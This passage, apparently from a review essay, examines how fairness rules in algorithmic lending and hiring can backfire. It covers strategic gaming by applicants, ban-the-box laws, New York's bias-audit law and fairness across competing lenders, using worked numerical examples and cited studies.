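| 50% | +12.75 |
| 60% | +9 |
| 90% | −2.25 |

Parity helps group B if the bank lends to half of group A, but it can harm group B, the group it was meant to protect, if the bank lends to 90% of group A. The risk is greatest when group B is small, because the bank would rather make some bad loans to group B than turn away many profitable customers in group A.

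The researchers tested this on credit-score data for Black and white Americans. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither measure lowered it, because the bank was already so cautious. Under other conditions, equal opportunity can also lead to harmful loans, or to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximizing bank would make.

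These results depend heavily on the assumed penalty for default. If a default took 75 points off a borrower's score instead of 150, no lending rate in the table would lower the average score. The model assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score and leaves out whatever the borrower wanted the money for. The case for parity is stronger if banks underestimate how reliably a group repays, because a profit-maximizing bank then lends the group too little.

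As a more direct remedy, the researchers suggest choosing the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 50% of group B if it could afford to. It would need a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, but it would not need to match group A's lending rate.

Their model covers a single round of lending, and later rounds can change the result. In a multi-round simulation using credit scores, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that statistical parity caused temporary harm, this time to the advantaged group, before leaving both groups better off than they started. Whether this happens depends on the starting conditions.

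### When the fairer policy also pays

Computer scientists now often study such feedback as performative prediction, where predictions change the population they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Mishler and Dalmasso and by Jin and colleagues in which models trained to be fair became unfair after they were deployed.

The change can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that uses past data to choose a compromise between its own losses and fairness. They ask when a fairer choice would have been better for both sides once borrowers' scores had changed. The key case is an applicant on whom the lender expects to break even today. If the loan is likely to make them a better customer, the lender gains later. With the bank and score changes described above, this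 applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, and their score rises by 30 points on average.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, giving fairness too little weight leaves the lender worse off without helping borrowers. The result applies when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also refuse good customers in the advantaged group, and its gains elsewhere have to outweigh that loss.

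A lender can gain from more accurate decisions even when the accuracy improves because a borrower's prospects have got worse. Suppose the lender measures its losses by counting wrong decisions, including refusals of people who would have repaid. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender has a 50% chance of being wrong whether it approves or refuses. If a bad loan cuts the applicant's chance of repaying to 10%, the lender can refuse the next application with a 90% chance of being right.

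## Applicants change what the rule sees, at unequal cost

Training takes time and money, and applicants can often change what the firm sees with less of both. They can take a course in exam technique, have someone rewrite their résumé, or open extra credit lines to raise a credit score. Researchers call this gaming, or manipulation, when it leaves the person no better qualified than before.

Strategic classification, the field that studies this, treats selection as a game. The firm first publishes its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change their application. A sensible applicant does so only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs no more than the acceptance is worth. The firm anticipates these responses when it chooses the rule.

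### One cut-off, two prices

Suppose that in both groups, people with a true score of 70 or more are qualified, and getting the job is worth 1. Adding a point to one's score costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so people in group A will add up to 10 points to get the job, and people in group B up to 5. If the firm sets its cut-off at 70, it also hires unqualified people with true scores as low as 60 in group A and 65 in group B.

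If everyone belonged to group A, the firm could solve the problem by raising the cut-off to 80, which only people with a true score of at least 70 would pay to reach. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, explain that earlier work had relied on this kind of adjustment. When everyone faces the same costs, a firm that knows them can get close to the best possible accuracy. With two groups and one cut-off, it can't:

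| Cut-off | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | hires unqualified people scoring 65 to 69 | none |
| 77 | hires unqualified people scoring 67 to 69 | rejects qualified people scoring 70 and 71 |
| 80 | none | rejects qualified people scoring 70 to 74 |

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. For a group with true standard τ and cost function c, the cut-off that sorts its members perfectly is the σ at which c(σ) = c(τ) + 1. In this example, that cut-off is 75 for group B and 80 for group A. A firm that wants to avoid mistakes always sets its cut-off within this range, where everyone wrongly accepted is in group A and everyone wrongly rejected is in group B. The result also holds for rules with several features if costs are linear. Applicants then spend their money on whichever feature raises their rating most per unit of cost.

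The firm's preferred end of the range depends on how applicants' costs change as scores rise. Suppose scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size, both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the firm, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. The firm then has no preference if each extra point costs the same, but it chooses the strict end if each extra point costs more than the last. Rising costs seem more likely for exams, and at the strict end all the mistakes are rejections of qualified people in group B.

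Standard measures can miss this. At a cut-off of 80, everyone the firm hires is qualified, so predictive parity holds. At 75, it hires every qualified person, so equal opportunity holds. Equalized odds fails in both cases, but an auditor would need the true scores to find that out, and the firm's records contain only the altered ones. Separate cut-offs of 80 and 75 would eliminate the mistakes, but Hu and colleagues rule them out because firms can rarely apply different rules to legally protected groups.

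### A subsidy that helps only the firm

If unequal costs cause the mistakes, an obvious remedy is to pay part of group B's costs. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In one of their examples, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, people are qualified from a score of 40 in group A and 30 in group B, as might happen if the test understated group B's ability. The firm chooses both the subsidy and the cut-off:

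| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group B's costs that the firm pays | 0% | 44% |
| Cut-off | 39.8 | 54.6 |
| Mistakes in group A | accepts people from 27.2 to 40 | none |
| Mistakes in group B | none | rejects people from 30 to 34.8 |
| Cost to a group B applicant with a true score of 35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The subsidy brings the two groups' costs closer together, so the firm can set a much stricter cut-off without rejecting many qualified people. No applicant in either group gains. The stricter cut-off costs group B more than the subsidy saves it. In group A, some people lose jobs they would have got by gaming, and others have to spend more to be accepted.

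A firm that wanted to help group B could avoid this by offering the subsidy without changing how it classifies people. It could also subsidize recourse, meaning steps that improve a person's real position, which is more useful than gaming. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies recourse subsidies when the cost of gaming stays the same. Once these subsidies are large enough, increasing them further narrows the gap between groups in how many people take such steps.

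### What qualified people have to spend

Even a firm that makes no mistakes can impose costs. With a cut-off of 80, a qualified person in group A with a true score of 70 has to spend the whole value of the job to get it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with what they call the social burden of a rule f:

social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | Y = 1 ].

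Here x is what a person's application would show without gaming, x′ is an altered version that the rule accepts, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. The formula averages the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted, including those who would give up because that cost is too high.

If qualified people's true scores are spread evenly from 70 to 99, raising the cut-off from 75 to 80 increases the average burden from 0.05 to 0.18 for group A and from 0.10 to 0.37 for group B. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a firm that improves its accuracy by accounting for gaming must also increase the burden. If group B's costs are a fixed multiple of group A's, as they are here, the gap between the groups' burdens grows too.

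They argue that firms should often accept some gaming to lower the burden on applicants, and a compromise can be stable. Suppose all applicants are in group A and the cut-off is 75. People with true scores from 65 to 74 all raise their scores to 75. Half of them are qualified, so a firm that weighs both mistakes equally has no reason to reject applicants who show a 75. The strictest cut-off, 80, is best only for a firm that can commit to it in advance and ignores what applicants spend.

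Milli and colleagues applied the burden measure to 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cut-off therefore widens the gap in burden even if raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, and widens it faster if it costs Black borrowers more. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of a point instead of measuring it.

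A concession meant to help can also fail when some people can use it more easily than others. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year. The policy widened the gap in tenure rates between men and women. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the extra year.

### When a fairness constraint widens the gap

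The groups don't need different costs for gaming to defeat a fairness rule. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, compare the most accurate cut-off with one that gives up some accuracy to reduce a gap between groups. The gap can be in overall acceptance rates, or in acceptance rates among qualified or unqualified people. Suppose acceptance rates depend on the lowest true score that gets in as follows:

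| Lowest true score that gets in | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 60 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 70 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 80 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The most accurate cut-off is 70, but the firm raises it to 80 to halve the gap between the groups from 30 points to 15. Everyone in both groups can then add 10 points to their score. People with true scores of 70 or more now pass the cut-off of 80, so the gap is 30 points again. If the firm had kept the cut-off at 70, people with true scores of 60 or more would have passed and the gap would have been 25 points, so the rule designed to be fairer is now less fair.

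This happens because a very low cut-off accepts nearly everyone and a very high one accepts nearly no one, so the gap is largest somewhere in between. Gaming lowers the effective cut-off. If a firm narrowed the gap by raising its cut-off, gaming moves the effective cut-off back towards the level where the gap is largest. Under the original rule, gaming moves it below that level, where the gap narrows again. If the firm had instead lowered its cut-off to 60, gaming would have reduced the effective cut-off to 50 and the gap to 10 points.

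Estornell and colleagues prove that, for cut-offs on a single score, the fairness-constrained rule becomes less fair than the unconstrained one over some range of gaming budgets if and only if it is stricter. The proof assumes that the gap has a single peak, as in the table. A firm is likely to choose a stricter cut-off when many members of the advantaged group score just above the original one, since rejecting them closes the gap with little loss of accuracy. They can also most easily game their way back in.

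The researchers tested this on data about reoffending, law students' bar exam results and crime rates in American communities. With a single feature, the fair cut-off was usually stricter than the accurate one. With several features, the reversal was common in the law school and community data but uncommon in the reoffending data, where the useful features were less closely tied to race. The experiments used real data but simulated the gaming, so they show how vulnerable the rules are but not how often people exploit them.

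An auditor who measured acceptance rates after people responded would see the wider gap, so the reversal supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

Keeping the fairness constraint secret would not prevent the reversal in the example above, because applicants there need to know only the cut-off. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that secrecy also does harm, because qualified people don't know what to aim for and more of them fail. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies, and report smaller gaps in experiments. But applicants in their model try repeatedly and eventually work out the real constraint, which few mortgage applicants could do.

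### Rules that reward cheating and training alike

Some applicants borrow somebody else's qualifications, for example by paying a stronger student to sit an exam. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, models this case. An unqualified person who cheats gets a qualified person's chance of acceptance, so the gain from cheating, like the gain from training, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In Coate and Loury's example, an employer that stopped hiring applicants with unclear results would halve the reward for both.

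A firm that wants to deter impostors therefore moves away from the cut-off that best rewards training. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad for the firm, it raises the cut-off for a group whose members are mostly unqualified and lowers it for a group whose members are mostly qualified. Zhang and colleagues show that these shifts can widen an existing gap between a mostly qualified group and a mostly unqualified one. When both groups are mostly unqualified, the shifts can narrow or even reverse the gap.

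*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can game the rule, improve their real qualifications or do nothing. Gaming takes less effort, but improvement usually raises the score more and also makes the person qualified. People just below the cut-off tend to risk gaming. People further down can't rely on it, so they improve if they can manage the effort. If a firm lowers the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to meet a fairness measure, more of the group will be close enough to the cut-off to try gaming, and fewer may improve.

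According to figures collected from lenders, regulators and the press, real improvement, such as repaying on time, adds roughly 45 to 85 points to a credit score, while gaming adds 7 to 45. One way to game a score is to rent a "tradeline", which means paying to be added to a stranger's credit account with a good record. The estimated cost is around $300 for gaming and $390 for improvement.

In their simulations, a lender that ignored these responses set cut-offs for four ethnic groups to satisfy equal opportunity. The cut-offs satisfied it on the original data but not after people had responded. The constraint also reduced improvement among Black borrowers. A lender that anticipated the responses satisfied equal opportunity with much smaller changes to its cut-offs, because nearly everyone improved enough to become qualified.

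That last result is probably too optimistic. In the simulation, improvement raises an unqualified person's score by 0.45 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so an 85-point gain is only about 15% of the range. When Alhanouti and Naghizadeh made improvement too costly, the lender had to change its cut-offs substantially to satisfy the fairness measures, which increased gaming by unqualified Black borrowers.

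### Treating similar people alike

A fixed cut-off also conflicts with individual fairness, because it can treat nearly identical applicants very differently. With a cut-off of 80, someone in group A with a true score of 70 can get the job by spending 1, while someone with a 69 has no worthwhile way to get it. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that any fixed cut-off that accepts some people and rejects others creates a jump like this, both in outcomes and in what people spend.

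Their solution is to draw the cut-off at random. Suppose the firm picks a whole number from 75 to 84, each equally likely, and applicants learn the number before they respond. In group A, someone with a true score of 69 then has a 50% chance of getting the job, and someone with a 70 has a 60% chance. Zuo and Khalili also show how to find the most accurate lottery that keeps such differences below a chosen limit. Similar people have similar chances under the lottery, but two people with identical scores can still get different results. In this example, the firm also hires more unqualified people than it would with a fixed cut-off of 80.

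Individual fairness, which requires a firm to treat similar applicants alike, can encourage gaming because an applicant only has to resemble someone the firm has already accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of candidates who model their résumés on those of successful applicants. Each person's best response then depends on which accepted applicants they can see, so people who know someone at the firm may have an advantage even if changing an application is equally hard for everyone.

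### Applications written with AI

Language models have made it very easy to game written applications. If a free writing tool let both groups in the first example add 10 points to their scores, a cut-off of 80 would sort everyone correctly and the unfair rejections would end. Unequal access to good tools would have the opposite effect. People also adapt to automated screening without any tool. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite research by Goergen and colleagues (2025), who found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an algorithm to assess them.

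Applications may also become less informative when they take less effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely applications on Freelancer.com were tailored to each job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. A tailored letter had been useful evidence because it took effort to write.

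Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Phelps's formula predicts the same pattern when a signal becomes noisier. These figures come from a simulation and may overstate the change in practice, because employers can turn to other evidence, such as interviews or work samples.

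*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to deal with unequal tools. The employer runs every résumé it receives through its own language model and considers the new version alongside the original. Suppose two equally good applicants would each score 60 unaided, and the cut-off is 75. One has a strong tool that raises the score to 75, and the other has a weak tool that raises it to 65. If the employer's tool also raises the second résumé to 75, both applicants pass.

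Cohen and colleagues prove that this scheme improves both accuracy and fairness when the employer accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. As the employer adds more rewritten versions, its decisions depend less on which tool the applicant used. The scheme deals only with differences that software can remove, so it would not help an applicant who couldn't afford interview coaching. It also does not restore the information that a carefully tailored letter used to provide.

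## Employers and lenders respond to fairness requirements

In models of gaming, applicants do most of the strategic adjusting, but a firm that has to meet a fairness requirement also looks for the least expensive way to deal with it. It can override a fair score, guess at information the law keeps from it, spend less on accurate prediction, or decide that the law doesn't cover it. The employer in Coate and Loury's model does something similar when it meets a parity rule by hiring people who have clearly failed the test.

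When this happens, the problem may be the fairness measure, the choice of what to regulate, or enforcement, and each needs a different remedy.

### A fair score and an unfair decision

Many models only make recommendations, and a person makes the final decision. Suppose a model recommends 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. Among recommended applicants, 80% are then qualified in group A but only 50% in group B. If a manager loses three times as much on a bad hire as they earn on a good one, hiring someone is profitable only when the chance that they are qualified is above 75%. A manager who can see applicants' groups therefore earns the most by hiring everyone recommended from group A and nobody from group B.

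Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove that a fair score nearly always leaves some users with an incentive to consider group membership. The proof uses two conditions. The first, fair treatment, is an approximate version of equalized odds. The second, rational fairness, requires that whoever uses the score can ignore group membership and still do almost as well as possible, whatever the decision and the payoffs. A score can meet both conditions only if base rates are nearly equal across groups or the available information perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people.

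If the chances of each recommendation match across groups to within about 5%, and no user could gain more than about 1% by looking at the group, the theorem implies that the groups' base rates differ by a factor of at most 1.22, unless prediction is perfect. In the example, they differ by a factor of 2.5.

A score that satisfies fair treatment gives users little reason to consider an applicant's group, which requires the same score to mean nearly the same thing in both groups. This is approximate predictive parity. Chouldechova found that predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds, and Morgan and Pass extend that result to approximate versions of the two conditions and to more than two outcomes. They use it to prove that fair treatment also conflicts with equalized odds.

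A choice between a risky option and a safe one shows how a manager can gain by considering an applicant's group. Suppose a qualified hire is worth 1, an unqualified hire is worth 0, and giving the work to a contractor is always worth 0.63. Among recommended applicants, a hire is worth 0.8 on average in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the manager should hire from group A and use the contractor instead of hiring from group B. Of the policies that ignore group, tossing a coin between hiring and using the contractor leaves the least to gain. Even then, the manager could do about 12% better in either group by taking group into account.

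Morgan and Pass show that discrimination benefits the decision-maker in some decisions, but not necessarily in all. A manager who needs only a 40% chance of a good hire will hire everyone recommended from both groups and gains nothing from considering group membership. A manager who needs a chance between 50% and 80%, or between 6% and 20%, gains from considering it. In the lower range, the manager would also hire people the rule did not recommend, but only from group A. A manager may still decline to discriminate, out of principle or because it is illegal.

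The manager's decisions violate equalized odds, because 80% of qualified people in group A get jobs and nobody in group B does. The regulator missed this by testing the recommendation instead of the final decision. Testing the final decision would catch the discrimination but would not remove the manager's motive to discriminate. A score with predictive parity would remove the motive, but its error rates would differ between the groups.

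### Equal shortlists, unequal hires

Managers can also undo a fairness rule without considering which group applicants belong to. Some firms require shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, partly because American law prohibits hiring quotas. Suppose 30 women and 70 men apply, equally able on average. An algorithm shortlists the ten best of each, and a manager hires ten people. If the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the hires are the ten best overall, typically three women and seven men, just as they would have been without the rule. If the manager's judgement is unrelated to the algorithm's, the hires are typically five women and five men.

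Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, estimated where real firms fall between these extremes. They had records of 799,000 applications to eight American technology companies. They trained one model to imitate the recruiters who drew up shortlists and another to imitate the hiring managers, then simulated a rule requiring equal numbers. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.43. In jobs where women were the minority of applicants, the results were:

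| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest that recruiters and managers agree more about candidates for technical jobs because hard skills are easier to judge from a résumé. The rule therefore tends to have less effect in the fields with the fewest women.

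In this calculation the managers hold everyone to one standard, so the drop from 50% to 41% does not reflect bias on their part. The result falls short for a firm that wants a balanced workforce. But with these figures, a woman who applies is still about one and a half times as likely as a man to become a finalist, which goes too far for a firm that wants equal chances for all applicants. Statistical parity, which is easily confused with the equal-numbers rule, would have slightly reduced the share of women, because recruiters at these companies had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men.

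The researchers' remedy is an algorithm that shortlists men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, it led to the most women among the hires, with little loss of quality. All of this assumes that managers don't change how they judge people once they know about the rule. They might assume that the women were shortlisted only to satisfy it, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research on affirmative action that gives some reason to worry about this. Even without that reaction, the firm's rule can't guarantee anything about who is hired, because it regulates only the shortlist.

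### Hiding criminal records

Another approach is to keep information from the employer. "Ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box on application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process. They are meant to give people with records a better chance of being considered, and many supporters hoped they would also help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

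Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B have a criminal record, and an employer wants to interview only people who are at least 70% likely not to have one. If the application includes a box asking about criminal records, the employer interviews the 80% of group A and the 60% of group B who have clean records. Without the box, it knows only the group averages, so it interviews everyone in group A and nobody in group B. People in group A with a record now get interviews, while people in group B without one lose theirs. People in group B with a record still don't get interviews.

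For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New York City and New Jersey, before and after bans on asking about criminal records took effect in 2015. They varied whether the applicant had a record and whether the name suggested a Black or a white man. According to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, employers that asked about records called back 13.4% of applicants without a record and 8.2% of those with one.

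The bans widened the racial gap in callbacks. White applicants got 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the bans and over 40% more afterwards, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After ‘Ban-the-Box’* also reported. Agan and Starr attribute the change to statistical discrimination. The applications also varied in whether the man had a school diploma or a GED, a certificate for people who left school without a diploma. In real data, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. If employers were using race to guess who had a record, they did it poorly, and seem to have relied on a stereotype when better evidence was on the same form.

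In *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen estimated that ban-the-box laws lowered the chance of being employed by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. They based these estimates on differences in when states and cities adopted the laws.

Later work has weakened that result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws, then compared estimates from two government surveys. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed. Those from the American Community Survey no longer showed a significant effect, although its much larger sample should have made an effect of that size easier to detect.

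In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the period to 2019, by which time many more laws applied to private employers. They found that employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree fell by three to four percentage points up to 2014 and rose by two points after that, with no significant effect overall. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Like Kaestner and Wang, I find it hard to believe that such narrow laws could have had so large an effect.

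The callback experiment is the better evidence about how an employer reacts once it drops the question. It is weaker evidence about employment, since a man who misses one interview may find work somewhere else. The laws may also have changed too little to do much harm or good. A survey cited by Kaestner and Wang found that 21% of businesses in Minneapolis and St Paul still had the question on their forms in 2016. Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law had a negligible effect on the jobs and pay of people with convictions, perhaps because employers ran the check later.

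Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, found a similar result in an employer's own records. People with a criminal record were no more likely to pass the final background check after two ban-the-box policies took effect. They suggest that employers may have put more weight on other criteria correlated with having a record.

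Agan and Starr found the problem with a simple comparison of callback rates by race, so no fairness measure failed here. The laws restrict what employers know but leave them free to decide as they like using the information that remains. Weak enforcement is a separate fault, but better enforcement of the same law could increase the number of employers who guess at the withheld information.

### Spending less on accuracy

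A regulator could avoid these problems by applying the measure to the final decision and enforcing it perfectly, but the firm would still control how much it spends on finding out who is qualified. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, compare a firm that must use one cut-off for everybody with a firm that must satisfy equal opportunity. American law is closer to the first requirement, since it bars firms from setting different cut-offs by race or sex.

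In the model, applicants are good or bad, and each gets a score from 0 to 100. If the firm invests nothing, the scores don't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. As the firm spends more on data and modelling, the scores of the two types move apart, faster in group A. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap between groups in 3,776 applications on Prosper, a lending platform, where their best model correctly classified 73% of men and 65% of women.

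Suppose the scores separate twice as fast in group A. At a certain level of investment, good applicants in group A score between 40 and 100 and bad ones between 0 and 60, while in group B the ranges are 20 to 100 and 0 to 80. Suppose also that accepting everyone in group B would cost the firm 15% more on the bad applicants than it earned on the good ones. With the cost function that Fu and colleagues use, their formulas give these results:

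| | One cut-off | Equal opportunity, same investment | Equal opportunity, firm chooses investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs for A and B | 60, 60 | 60, 47 | 70, 63 |
| Good applicants accepted in A | 67% | 67% | 43% |
| Good applicants accepted in B | 50% | 67% | 43% |
| Bad applicants accepted in B | 25% | 42% | 25% |

In the middle column, group B gains, group A loses nothing, and the firm is worse off, as supporters of equal opportunity expect. The firm then reduces its learning effort by a quarter because better scores are now worth less to it. They let it accept more good applicants from group A, but equal opportunity requires it to match every such increase in group B, where it also has to accept more bad applicants. With less accurate scores, the firm raises both cut-offs, and good applicants in both groups do worse than under a single cut-off.

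Fu and colleagues prove that investment is never higher under equal opportunity, or under any rule that lowers group B's cut-off relative to group A's. In this example, equal opportunity harms group B only if the bad applicants would cost the firm at least about 10% more than the good ones bring in. Otherwise, group B gains more from the lower cut-off than it loses from the reduced accuracy.

Two extensions address likely objections. In the first, the firm's data about group B improve more slowly when the rule reduces acceptances in both groups. In the second, even if equal opportunity encouraged enough of group B to become qualified to match group A, the firm would still invest less than it does with a single cut-off and a less qualified group B.

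I would question the assumption that one investment improves the scores of both groups in fixed proportion. A firm can often spend money on group B alone, for instance by buying rental payment histories for people with thin credit files. In Fu and colleagues' profit formulas, for a given overall effort, sharper scores for group B alone are worth more to the firm under equal opportunity than under a single cut-off, because the firm has to accept more of the group and wants to choose well. The model also contains only one firm, so it can't show what happens if the firm's competitors aren't subject to the rule.

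This case comes closer than the earlier ones to a fault in the measure, because the right-hand column satisfies equal opportunity exactly while both groups are worse off. Equal opportunity compares the two acceptance rates but sets no minimum for either. A regulator could block this particular response by adding a minimum accuracy requirement for each group.

### Testing a rule by the behaviour it produces

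*Strategic Best-Response Fairness Framework for Fair Machine Learning* proposes building applicants' responses into the definition of fairness. It considers groups that start out identical and face identical payoffs, and an algorithm that may have learned from biased data. The algorithm is strategic best-response fair if the groups behave identically in equilibrium. The framework complements Fu and colleagues' model, where only the firm responds.

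Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium fails this test because the two groups start out identical but train at different rates. Warut Khern-am-nuai, one of the researchers behind the framework, also warns in Burke's *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies* that statistical parity can weaken the incentive to qualify. *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), a conference version, shows that many existing fair algorithms fail the test. An earlier version, *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions*, names equalized odds as an exception, but one that firms can't use in many practical settings. The researchers' alternative removes the statistical links between group membership and the other factors the algorithm considers, such as school grades that are lower in poor districts.

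When statistical parity fails this test, the measure itself is at fault, because the employer complied fully and the regulator checked the actual hires. But a hiring lottery would satisfy the new definition, as it does equalized odds, even though nobody would train. The definition also applies only to groups that start out identical, so it doesn't cover the common case where one group finds it harder to qualify.

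### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit, and to tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selected 50% of one group and 32% of another, the second group's ratio would be 0.64. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using that tool after publishing the figure.

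For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that describes the score as one consideration among several can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't tell whether it is right. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

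Employers also have an incentive to read the rules that way. A published ratio of 0.64 could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation. The few published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, which would make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

The city's enforcement did little to change that calculation. According to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies under the law and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

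Better inspections would deal with employers that ignore the law, but not with those that have decided its definition doesn't cover them. Morgan and Pass's manager, who consults the score and then decides partly by group, might well fall outside the rules because the score would be only one of the things the manager weighed. A broader definition would cover that employer, but the audit would still examine only the tool's selections, which in this case satisfy equalized odds, unless the city also required the employer to report whom the manager hired.

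## Fair rules at several firms can add up to an unfair market

An audit under New York's law covers one employer's tool, but most people apply to several employers, and borrowers turned down by one bank can try another. Applicants often care most about getting at least one job offer or loan. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity, good borrowers in one group can still be more likely than those in another to end up without a loan.

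### Equal chances at each lender, unequal chances overall

Their measure, equal opportunity under competition, considers only people who would repay a loan. It requires that the same share of them in each group get at least one offer.

Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good borrowers in both groups, so each satisfies equal opportunity. Each has enough data on group A to train its own model for that group, but not enough on group B, so both buy the same model from a vendor for group B. In group A the lenders' mistakes are independent, so both reject the same good borrower 4% of the time (20% of 20%), and 96% of good borrowers get at least one offer. In group B the lenders reject exactly the same people, so only 80% of good borrowers get an offer.

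The general formula uses β₁ and β₂, the shares of good borrowers whom each lender rejects. Equal opportunity makes these the same in both groups. It also uses ρ, the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about good borrowers in a group, which is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if they always match. The chance that both lenders reject a good borrower is

β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂, where σ = √(β(1 − β)) for each lender.

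The first term is the chance of two rejections if the decisions were independent, and the second adjusts for how far the mistakes coincide. Because the first term is the same in both groups, it cancels out when one group's chance is subtracted from the other's. The gap is therefore

σ₁σ₂|ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations in the two groups. In the example, σ is 0.4 for both lenders and the correlations are 0 and 1, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points. It would reach 20 points if the lenders never rejected the same good borrower in group A. When two lenders have the same error rate and it is no higher than 50%, the gap can't exceed that rate, so more accurate models limit the problem.

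The calculation assumes that a second offer is worth nothing, but two offers let a borrower compare interest rates or a job candidate bargain for a better wage. Good borrowers in both groups get 1.6 offers on average, but in group B the offers go to fewer people. The gap in welfare would fall to 8 points if a second offer were worth half as much as the first, and to zero if it were worth the same.

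Lenders can also produce a gap between groups by serving different people, even if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each lender wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers. Everyone in group A can apply to both lenders, but half of group B can apply to only one, perhaps because the other has no branch nearby. Good borrowers have a 96% chance of an offer if they can apply to both lenders and an 80% chance if they can apply to only one. The average for group B is 88%, 8 points below group A. In general, if two lenders each reject a good borrower with probability β, the gap is β(1 − β) times the difference between the groups in the share of people who can apply to both.

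In these examples, the lenders don't adjust to each other and the borrowers don't choose where to apply, so the interaction isn't strategic. The examples also don't support the strong claim, because a regulator could find the gap by running both lenders' models on the same applicants and checking whom each lender serves.

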